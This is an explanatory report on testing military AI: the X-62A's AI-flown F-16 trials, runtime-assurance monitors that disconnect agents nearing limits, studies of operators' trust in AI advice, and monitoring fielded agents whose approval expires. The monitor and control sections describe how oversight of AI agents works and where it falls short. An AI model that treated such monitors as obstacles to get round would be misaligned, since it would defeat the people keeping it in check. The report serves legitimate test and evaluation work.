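The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, three companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory loaded their agents into it and flew for several days, with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The X-62A's opponents and weapons were still simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

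Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, told an audience that the software performed differently in the real aircraft than it had in simulation. He said that many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation "were reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Wallin was describing other people's flights and did not say which ones. Defense News reports that the safety pilots never had to take over during the September 2023 dogfights. Both accounts can be true if the shut-offs happened earlier and developers changed the behaviours before the dogfights.

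When a pilot switches off an agent halfway through a manoeuvre, testers do not learn how it would have ended. The manoeuvre may have been dangerous, or sound but unlike anything a human would do. Testers could simulate the rest from the moment of the switch-off, but they were flying partly because they did not fully trust the simulator. Wallin's CNAS report *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that operators work with developers from early in a programme. If a pilot objects to a manoeuvre in the simulator, the programme loses an afternoon, which is much less expensive than a flight.

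### Runtime assurance

The Air Force could put unproven software in control of a jet with people aboard because another system could override it. Under this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a simpler monitor that engineers check separately watches the aircraft. If the AI is about to break a limit, a switch transfers control to a backup.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a common design using two regions. The *safe region* contains the states in which the vehicle is within its limits and has not, for example, hit anything. The *recovery region* is the smaller part of it from which the backup can always keep the vehicle safe. The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in the recovery region. For example, a jet diving steeply at 100 metres is still in the safe region because it has not crashed, but no backup can save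 it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, which the Air Force already has on some fighters. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre: roll upright and pull up. In a simplified version, suppose a jet dives at speed *v* and angle *γ* below the horizontal, takes *t* seconds to roll upright, and then pulls up with a steady acceleration *a* at constant speed. The height it loses is

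$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}(1 - \cos\gamma)$$

At 200 metres per second, with a one-second roll and a pull-up of 40 metres per second squared (about 4 g), a jet loses 234 metres of height recovering from a 30-degree dive and 673 metres recovering from a 60-degree dive. The monitor must therefore switch at a greater height in the steeper dive, with some margin in both cases.

The calculation uses the jet's speed, angle and height, and doesn't depend on how the AI chose to dive. Engineers can therefore check the monitor once and keep it while the AI changes, as long as the aircraft and its limits stay the same. This makes runtime assurance particularly useful for testing adaptive systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the monitor a deterministic "wrapper" and notes that testers can explore more aggressively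 with one in place.

The X-62A's monitor is a set of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it tracks more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said things "still look like they're going bad initially", but then slowly improve. He also said every AI flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

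With the trips in place, teams could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. That pace helped development but, as with weekly releases, left little evidence about any one version. Repeating a flight may not provide much evidence either. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that a learned algorithm might do the same thing twice and produce "two completely different outcomes".

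The trips protect the aircraft, but they do not make the agent competent. An agent that triggered one every ten minutes could fly safely all day at Edwards and still be useless in combat, where an enemy would attack while the jet was returning to steady flight. Testers should therefore publish how often the trips fire and count each one against the agent. In a missile-evasion trial that Aerospace America describes, a run ended when the agent dodged a simulated missile, was hit by it or exceeded a safety limit. A success rate that left out the runs ended by a safety limit would overstate the agent's performance.

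The method also works only for limits that engineers can define and measure. The guidebook says that working out a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own verification. Height above the ground is a fairly easy limit. A rule against attacking friendly aircraft is much harder, since the monitor would have to identify friendly aircraft and might need a learned model to do so.

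A drone has no safety pilot, so its backup controller must recover from danger alone. Engineers may not be able to verify a controller capable of this in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that the controller's plans can be checked during flight instead. If the newest plan fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. They proved the method safe under its assumptions and applied it to groups of simulated F-16s. The neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

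### Against a human pilot

In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, an officer from the school says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

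Hefron and Valpiani would not say how often the AI won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. The flights support that claim for this aircraft, with its safety trips and two people aboard. They are weak evidence about who would win a real fight, partly because an enemy would not broadcast its position, whereas the two jets sent each other data throughout, as TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* notes.

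Stronger claims have come without data that outsiders can check. Fortune (2024) reported in May that there had been about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Shield AI's co-founder told TWZ that the company's AI fighter pilot wins 99.9 percent of its engagements. Measuring a loss rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of engagements, so his figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

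Valpiani also said that no civil or military pathway existed for certifying machine learning in flight-critical systems, although the flights had shown how to test it.

### Twenty-seven intercepts

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, says the X-62A trials still lacked real sensors, a contested environment, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The Air Force addressed the lack of real sensors in April 2026 with a series of flights called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracks other aircraft by their heat, and an agent used the pod's data to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

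| Trial | Aircraft | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | Simulator, without error | AI won 5 of 5 |
| ACE, December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated | Simulated | "Some differences" from simulation |
| ACE, September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Included data from the F-16 | No count of wins |
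| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 | Infrared pod on the X-62A | 27 intercepts in 8 flights |

Lockheed Martin said its objective was to show that real sensor data could guide the agent's behaviour. Even a handful of intercepts would have been convincing evidence of that, so 27 are plenty. They also weaken the most pessimistic reading of Browne and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that perception was closer to an insurmountable barrier than a technical hurdle.

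A Lockheed Martin vice president went further and said that the AI closed the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The 27 intercepts are poor evidence of reliability because Lockheed Martin does not say how many the agent attempted. If it attempted 27 and the trials were independent, the result shows at least 92 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. If it attempted 30 and three failed, the figure drops to 79 percent. If intercepts within a flight tended to succeed or fail together, the eight flights are effectively the trials, and eight successes show at least 75 percent.

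The company also does not define a successful intercept beyond reaching a "tactical intercept position", or report how often the safety pilot stepped in. It does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape, or whether one version of the agent flew all 27 intercepts. A unit in northern Europe would also want to know about the weather, because cloud absorbs infrared. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not give the number of intercepts.

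New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends tightly controlled tests of this kind. Engineers hold everything else steady to isolate one problem at a time. That is good engineering, but the result applies only to that problem. Browne and colleagues point out that a pilot's displays in combat may show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. Lockheed Martin mentions a single target, so the agent probably did not have to pick out an enemy from a confused picture.

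DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the Air Force will add a radar, more computing power and modern networking to the X-62A so that researchers can test several sensors and agents together. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another supplier's agent on the jet and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

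### Experiments on battle management

In 2025 the Air Force also tried AI outside the cockpit, in three experiments called DASH on tools for battle management, the work of deciding which forces should do what. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, told Osborn (2026) that the service was already getting more data to decision makers and wanted to know whether they would need machines to absorb some of it. The Air Force used the experiments to find out whether AI was ready, how good it was and how much more development industry's tools needed.

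Ohlund said that "all of the hypotheses" had turned out to be true, with varying levels of improvement. But a question such as how good the AI is needs a measurement rather than a true-or-false answer, and he gave none. To judge the tools, an outsider would need to know how many problems the teams worked on, who scored the answers, and how well experienced staff did on the same problems without AI. DASH may have produced this information. Without it, Ohlund's statement is evidence that the sponsor was pleased, but a commander could not use it to decide which tasks to hand over to the AI.

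### Drone wingmen, one step at a time

The Air Force plans to use what it learns from these flights in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril are building the first two types, and the service hopes to begin fielding them by 2030. In December 2024 at least 12 AI agents were under test at Edwards, none of them meant for the drones. Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who commanded the test wing there, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force leveraging AI flight experiments to inform future testing efforts* that the Air Force was using the agents to learn how to test such software. He expected autonomy to reach the drones through an "iterative process" with "varying levels of autonomy". Officials quoted in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* also treat the drones' initial abilities as a starting point.

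The guidebook's task-based certification would suit this plan. It resembles the licence that Tate and colleagues proposed, with tasks added as the system matures. A drone might qualify first to hold formation with a fighter, then to search an area, and later to intercept an aircraft chosen by its human controller. For each task, testers could compare the drone's performance with the proficiency standard for human pilots. But according to the guidebook, a suitable human standard may not exist, and some standards depend on an expert's opinion.

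Browne and colleagues think staged adoption fails to address the main problem, because keeping an autonomous aircraft close to a piloted one does not improve its situational awareness. Whether they are right depends on which tasks come first. If a pilot in an F-22 identifies the target, the drone can do useful work with limited perception of its own. But a drone that must tell friend from enemy when the radio link fails faces the full perception problem, however gradually it was introduced.

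Operators are involved much earlier than they were with the Q-53 radar. The Air Force has set up an Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use the drones in combat. According to Arellano, in *AFTC reshapes developmental test for faster capability delivery*, the unit flies the drones during the same period as the developmental testers. If its pilots dislike a manoeuvre, developers can hear about it while the software is still easy to change, as CNAS recommends. In July 2026, pre-production drones took part in an operational test at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

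A unit that has spent years helping to shape a drone may find it hard to judge it impartially, so someone outside the programme should be free to add tests, as DOT&E did when it added volleys to the Q-53's tests.

The Air Force will also need more flights than one X-62A can provide. It is converting six ordinary F-16s so that a pilot can switch between human and AI control, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that one was flying with an AI agent. Testers will use these jets to try several agents at once, at longer range than a dogfight. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

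As the number of flights grows, so does the work of establishing what each agent did and why. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, has said that traditional post-flight analysis by engineers will not work in operations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, advised by his unit, is therefore developing ARCADE, an AI tool that helps crews review missions. ARCADE's output can contain made-up facts or misinterpretations of pilots' jargon, and a researcher on the project expects pilots to adopt it only if they trust it.

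## Studies of operators' trust

Testers want to know whether operators rely on an AI system where it works well and doubt it where it works badly. A pilot who distrusts a tool such as ARCADE will leave it switched off, while one who trusts it completely may repeat its made-up facts in the next briefing. Testers can ask operators what they think of the system, watch what they do with its advice, or measure how well person and machine perform together, though the results can differ depending on the method.

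### Asking, watching and scoring

Trust questionnaires have operators rate how much they agree with statements such as "The system is dependable." Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 such questionnaires for automation, robots and computers, and warn that their quality varies widely. Testers can repeat a short questionnaire during a task to check whether a person trusts the system. A longer one can help show why, but it is better given before or after a mission, and too many questions tire people and make their answers worse. Questionnaires also capture only what a person is aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend adding behavioural and physiological measures.

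The main behavioural measure is reliance. In a typical experiment, a person gives an answer, sees the AI's and may then change her own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the two answers initially differ. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that she rejects. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test whether reliance is appropriate by varying how trustworthy the tool is and measuring how much people then rely on it. In flight trials, the moments when a safety pilot switches off the AI provide similar evidence.

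Asking operators for their own answer first may itself change their behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026; XAI is explainable AI) cites earlier work in which people over-relied on the AI's advice less when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. Operators in such a test are therefore probably more careful than they would be in a headquarters where they see the AI's answer first.

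People also rely on systems they distrust. Razin and Alexander describe experiments in which people under stress followed a robot into danger even though they did not trust it. An overworked operator may accept a system's advice because she has no time to check it, while another operator may say she trusts the system and still check every answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people protecting drones from cyber attack, therefore records questionnaire scores and logged decisions separately.

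How well the person and the machine do together matters most to a commander. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that an AI that is 95 percent reliable can do worse in use than one that is 90 percent reliable, if its errors are harder for operators to correct. Suppose operators correct one in five of the first AI's errors and four in five of the second's, and never overrule a right answer. The first team is then right 96 percent of the time and the second 98 percent.

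### One hundred recommendations

Suppose an AI helps an operator decide whether vehicles in drone footage are military or civilian. It makes 100 recommendations, and 80 are right. There are only two possible answers, so when she rejects a recommendation, she corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 (final answer right) | 4 (final answer wrong) | 80 |
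| AI wrong | 14 (final answer wrong) | 6 (final answer right) | 20 |

Her over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, and her under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The team is right in 76 + 6 = 82 cases out of 100. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *u* is under-reliance and *o* is over-reliance, the general formula is

$$\text{team accuracy} = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

The AI alone would score 80 percent, so the operator's checking adds only two percentage points. But she has some ability to spot errors, since the team would have averaged 74 percent if she had accepted 90 recommendations at random.

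A satisfaction survey would miss nearly all of this. She agreed with the AI nine times out of ten and might well give it nine out of ten, because unless someone tells her, she doesn't know that 14 of those answers were wrong. A second operator accepts 70 of the right recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones. His under-reliance is higher, at 12.5 percent, but his over-reliance is only 20 percent and his team is right 86 percent of the time. He has rejected 26 recommendations, though, and may well give the AI a lower score. Training that made operators like him behave more like her might therefore raise satisfaction and lower accuracy.

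Team accuracy counts the 14 errors she let through and the 4 she introduced as equally bad, although calling a civilian vehicle military could be far worse than the reverse. It also needs to be compared with her accuracy without the AI, because if she scores 85 percent alone, the AI has made her worse.

The rates also depend on which cases testers count. Suppose she had already reached the same wrong answer as the AI in 10 of the 14 cases. The definition in *Adjust for Trust* excludes those 10, leaving 10 of the original 20. She switched to a wrong answer in 4 of these, so her over-reliance is 40 percent instead of 70. A test report should state which cases it counts.

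### Patriot and Vincennes

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that they were not missiles and stop the engagements. They did not because their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it. Before the war, testers had used a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included.

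It was reasonable for the crews to trust Patriot against missiles. But its nine successful intercepts didn't show how often it would mistake a friendly jet for a missile, and trusting it more in general would have made the shootdowns more likely. Razin and Alexander want testers to aim for calibrated trust, and note that contractors often have an interest in maximising trust instead.

Too little trust in a system can also cause deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Lower trust, which might have helped the Patriot crews, would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes.

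### The Center's 114 soldiers

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways to determine whether AI systems are trustworthy before it fields them. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reports that, while the Center was being set up, Kim Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, spoke at a defence conference about the balance of roles between people and machines. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey set out to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

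| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled equipment, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems in mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
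| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones, and 6 trained with the armed robot |

The researchers spent a month with one group of soldiers, from before their training until after the mock battles. They clipped cameras and audio recorders to uniforms, filmed the planning and the reviews afterwards, and ran focus groups. They then built the virtual environment using the terrain from the table-top exercise and the mistakes that people and machines had made in the earlier events. Its software recorded performance and reliance, so testers could compare what soldiers said with what they did.

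Mezzacappa and colleagues also wrote a new questionnaire, because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young service members with little experience of soldiers' operations. It asked whether soldiers would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire or protecting a flank. They checked the draft with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Three groups made sense: whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. A fourth group contained positive questions about trust, but the results for these ran opposite to the expected direction. The researchers conclude that the draft may not be a clear measure of trust, and suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

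The live-fire event came closest to a controlled experiment. The laboratory divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones performed with different success, which is how researchers usually test calibration. If the groups were equal, each had six people. If scores on a five-point scale also had a standard deviation of half a point, a comparison of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 points, which is large on that scale. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. That is surely evidence about the drones' trustworthiness, and Mezzacappa and colleagues call it an important data point on soldiers' trust.

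The researchers were still processing the data in 2025, and no trust results from the 114 soldiers seem to have appeared since. The Center published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons in April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The soldier studies have produced better measurement methods, but no public figure for how well soldiers' trust matches what the weapons can do.

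### Telling people what the tests found

Testers can try to calibrate trust by telling operators about a system's record, its confidence in each answer or its known weaknesses. The best evidence from a military sample comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken part in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

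The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task, and others as still being tested and trained.

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), whether it was an AI or a person. The description made almost no difference to the civilians (11.7 percent against 11.4). The cadets' ratio is more reliable than their percentages, because the paper gives their overall rate of switching as 14 percent, which is higher than the rate for either kind of adviser. The two sets of figures are probably based on different totals.

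Cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. On the easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves, the estimated rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance in practice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove this.

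The evidence for better calibration is weaker than it looks. The experiment randomised whether the advice was right, so an adviser was right about half the time under either description, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. The best policy was to ignore every adviser, so a cadet who kept her first answer out of stubbornness would have looked well calibrated. The cadets also had more reason than the civilians to keep their first answers, since they got 77 percent of the practice images right and the civilians got only 52 percent.

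Kahn and colleagues looked for excessive distrust and report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44 percent of the time and civilians 45 percent. They say these figures cover only advice that contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy images each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce about 524 cases of AI advice in all, close to the paper's total of 516. That total therefore seems to include cases in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Some of the supposed distrust would then be cadets keeping an answer that was right from the start.

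One sentence about testing changed what future officers did, even though the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate. This is the more useful result for testers. Operators may act on a tester's statement without being able to check it, so testers should claim no more than their evidence supports.

Describing a system's weaknesses had a smaller effect in an experiment on civilians. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions each, with an AI's assessment of whether each lesion was cancerous. Beforehand, different groups saw no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that a slight blur or rotation could greatly change the AI's answer. Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and the effect appeared in participants' ratings of individual cases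 but not in a general trust questionnaire.

Even there, the warning made a difference in only three of six comparisons of trust with measures of the AI's accuracy. The introductions explained about 3 percent of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the set of 15 images that participants saw, and so the AI's performance on them, explained about 31 percent. The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but their statistical models of this did not work properly, so they could have missed an improvement. Participants gave only opinions and never had to decide whether to act on the AI's answer.

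Showing the AI's confidence may help even less. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which confidence scores hardly affected trust, while the AI's stated and observed accuracy affected it more. If operators of the image classifier that did well in desert and badly in snow would ignore a low confidence score, it is safer to have the system withhold the answer.

The same paper cites a finding that people made more accurate final decisions when researchers presented the AI as more confident than it was, presumably because those people had been ignoring good advice. This is awkward for anyone who wants to calibrate trust. A tester should still not exaggerate the AI's confidence, because the operator would then lose the warning that the AI is unsure.

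Making operators think may work better than giving them more to read. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several decision aids and found that questions from the AI significantly improved people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but written explanations did not. An aircraft-recognition tool could ask, for instance, whether the operator has checked the tail.

None of these experiments gave soldiers a measured error rate for particular conditions and then checked whether their reliance matched it. That would be the most direct test of a graded assessment. Testers could tell one group of soldiers that the classifier is right 96 percent of the time in desert and 62 percent in snow, tell another only that it passed with 92.6 percent accuracy overall, and compare how often each group accepts wrong answers in snow.

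### Trust belongs to somebody

Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of DOT&E, argue that testers must assess trust more than once and in relation to the people who do the trusting. Trust depends on the person and their goal as well as on the system. An operator needs to know what a drone can do and when, a regulator may need a different kind of evidence, and a developmental tester may need to see the algorithm. Operators also learn from training and experience, so a trust score from the first day may be out of date within a month. If the system also learns, both the operator's trust and the system itself are changing.

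In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate adds that there are several kinds of trust, and that designers cannot build any of the important ones into a system. A developer can make a drone avoid trees, but a crew that saw the previous model crash may still refuse to fly the new one.

The argument also applies to performance. Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says that many programmes assume a person will correct the machine's errors but do not effectively test whether she does. They often ignore that she may overrule the machine when it is right. Boardman, of Dstl, wants tests to cover users' training and their understanding of the system, and to be repeated whenever the conditions of use change, if necessary in the theatre of war. A 2021 workshop on operational testing reached a similar view. Its report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, from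 ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends asking whether a tool is useful and usable, and whether operators use it appropriately.

A programme office could object that testing on these terms never ends. Some of the work can start before there are any operators to test. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose a score based on checklists of development practices, such as whether end users helped to write the requirements. If a programme has no procedure for replacing its model, testers following the checklist ask for a demonstration during live testing. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but a programme could satisfy every item and still have operators who accept 70 percent of the AI's errors. A licence could also limit the work by covering only operators who have completed a particular course, since testers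 would then need to sample only people with that training.

### Thousands of runs, tens of people

A laboratory can run a model 10,000 times overnight, but Helmer and colleagues say that for most systems, testers might get tens of human participants at best. They call the scale of AI testing "fundamentally incompatible with human users".

More trials per person do little to make up for the shortage. Suppose 30 operators each see 20 wrong recommendations and accept 70 percent of them overall. If all 600 decisions were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But some people are more trusting than others, so one person's decisions resemble each other. If *k* people make *m* decisions each, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is *ρ*, the number of independent decisions that would give the same precision is

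$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 600 decisions give as much information as about 90 independent ones, and the margin is nearly 10 points. If each operator saw 200 wrong recommendations instead of 20, the 6,000 decisions would be equivalent to about 99 independent ones and the margin would still be 9 points, so testers would need more operators to reduce it much.

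Over-reliance is harder to observe when the AI is good, because it shows only when the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time, an operator has to work through about 2,000 recommendations to encounter 20 wrong ones, which takes more than 33 hours at one a minute.

Testers can save time by running the AI alone, collecting its errors and planting them among the cases that operators see. The operators then work with a less accurate AI than the real one, and may become suspicious of it. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A test with many planted errors therefore probably makes operators look more vigilant than they would be in service.

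Simulated operators would remove the shortage of operators if they behaved like real ones. ARLIS recommends simulating users in their working context, but Helmer and colleagues concluded three years later that there was still no validated way to do this. Testers could still use a simulation to choose which cases to put to their 30 people. They should not use it to estimate how often people accept errors, because that rate is what is in doubt.

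Frequent updates also use up participants. If a team wanted 30 new operators for each weekly release, it would need 1,560 in a year. It could invite the same people back, but they would bring habits from earlier versions. Operators in the field would have these habits too, so returning participants may be the better sample for a system already in service.

### What operators expect after an update

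An operator who works with an AI for long enough learns where it tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats her mental model of the AI as a list of inputs on which she trusts it to be right, and argues that an updated system should stay compatible with her expectations.

An update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of operator and AI less accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 80 daytime images and wrong on 20 night images. The operator knows this, so she accepts its answers by day and classifies the night images herself. If she makes no mistakes, the team scores 100 percent. A new version gets all 20 night images right but 10 of the daytime ones wrong. The AI's score has risen from 80 percent to 90, but if she keeps her old habits, she will accept the 10 new errors and the team's score will fall from 100 percent to 90. A tester can check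 for this problem by running both versions on the same recorded data and counting the new errors in cases where operators have learned to accept the AI's answers.

The civilian evidence suggests that people keep their old habits of trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often went on trusting a system after an update lowered its performance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) explains that someone who has seen an AI do well in one task may expect it to do as well in the next, even if that task is very different.

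Announcing an update may help restore operators' trust, but it won't necessarily make that trust better calibrated. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites a finding that simply telling users the model had changed could help repair their trust after failures. If the notice alone restores trust, it could do so even when the update has fixed nothing. A notice to operators should therefore state the conditions in which the system now performs better or worse. If an agent's behaviour changes through its memory, there may be no release to announce.

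No published study seems to have measured soldiers' mental models before and after an update. Researchers could borrow a design from *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), in which people worked with a face-recognition system without being told whether its model had changed between trials. The study looked at whether they could detect a change, how long they spent on the task, how many results they checked and what they decided. The Army's laboratory already gives soldiers trust questionnaires after the platoon missions of its mock battles and again after the company missions, and it could update some of the drones in between.

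## Observation of systems in service

Testers can recruit only a few dozen operators for a trial, but once a system is in service, its users produce evidence every day. Suppose a planning agent makes a dangerous mistake in one plan out of 5,000. A test of 230 plans would miss the mistake about 95% of the time. If 100 headquarters each ask for 20 plans a day, the mistake will occur about every two or three days, but someone still has to notice it.

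Some faults develop only after the test. An agent's memory takes weeks to fill, operators take time to form habits, and an enemy can adapt to a system only after encountering it. For such reasons, the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends "post-acceptance testing". Testers collect logs and users' comments, run realistic scenarios on the fielded system, and have a red team try to make it fail. This work takes staff and equipment, can interrupt operations, and produces data that the force must protect. The guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so its advice does not formally cover an agent that only makes plans.

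Kapusta and colleagues make approval depend on observation in service. In their scheme, a system keeps its assured status only while it stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks.

### An approval that runs out

The table gives an example of the expiry conditions and named owner that Richard and colleagues propose, written for an invented agent that plans supply convoys for a brigade.

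| Term | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | 90 days after the last full test | Slow change that nobody notices |
| Declared change | A new model, tool or data source | Old evidence may not apply to the new version |
| New conditions | A move to another country | The tests covered different roads and threats |
| Change in behaviour | More failures than in testing | Memory can change the agent without an update |
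| Incident | A plan that sends trucks into a known minefield | The tests missed a fault |
| Owner | A named officer who can suspend the agent | Everyone sees a warning and nobody acts |

An expiry date takes effect even if nobody notices a trigger event. To choose the date, testers could compare the agent's margin above the minimum success rate with its likely rate of decline. If the agent succeeds 85 percent of the time, the minimum is 80 percent, and earlier versions lost up to one percentage point a month, the margin would last five months. A 90-day approval would leave some room for error in those figures. It is harder to decide how much change in behaviour should lead to a retest, a return to an older version or retirement, which Richard and colleagues describe as unresolved.

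An approval could also expire during a battle, so its terms should state what happens then. The agent might continue to make suggestions that staff check in full, or a commander might extend the approval for a week and sign the decision.

### Thirty-four successes, then thirty

An agent can give different answers to the same problem on the same day, so a tester who suspects that it has changed must first allow for this variation. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring it through repeated runs with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Later results outside the normal range suggest a real change.

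Suppose the convoy agent produced a workable plan in 34 of 40 runs before fielding, and in 30 of 40 three months later. Its success rate has fallen from 85 percent to 75. To compare this fall with chance, the tester divides it by its standard error, using the success rate of 80 percent across all 80 runs:

$$z = \frac{0.85-0.75}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20 \times \left(\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{40}\right)}} = \frac{0.10}{0.089} \approx 1.1$$

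At the usual 5 percent significance level, *z* would have to reach 1.96. An agent that had not changed would show a difference as large as the one observed, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

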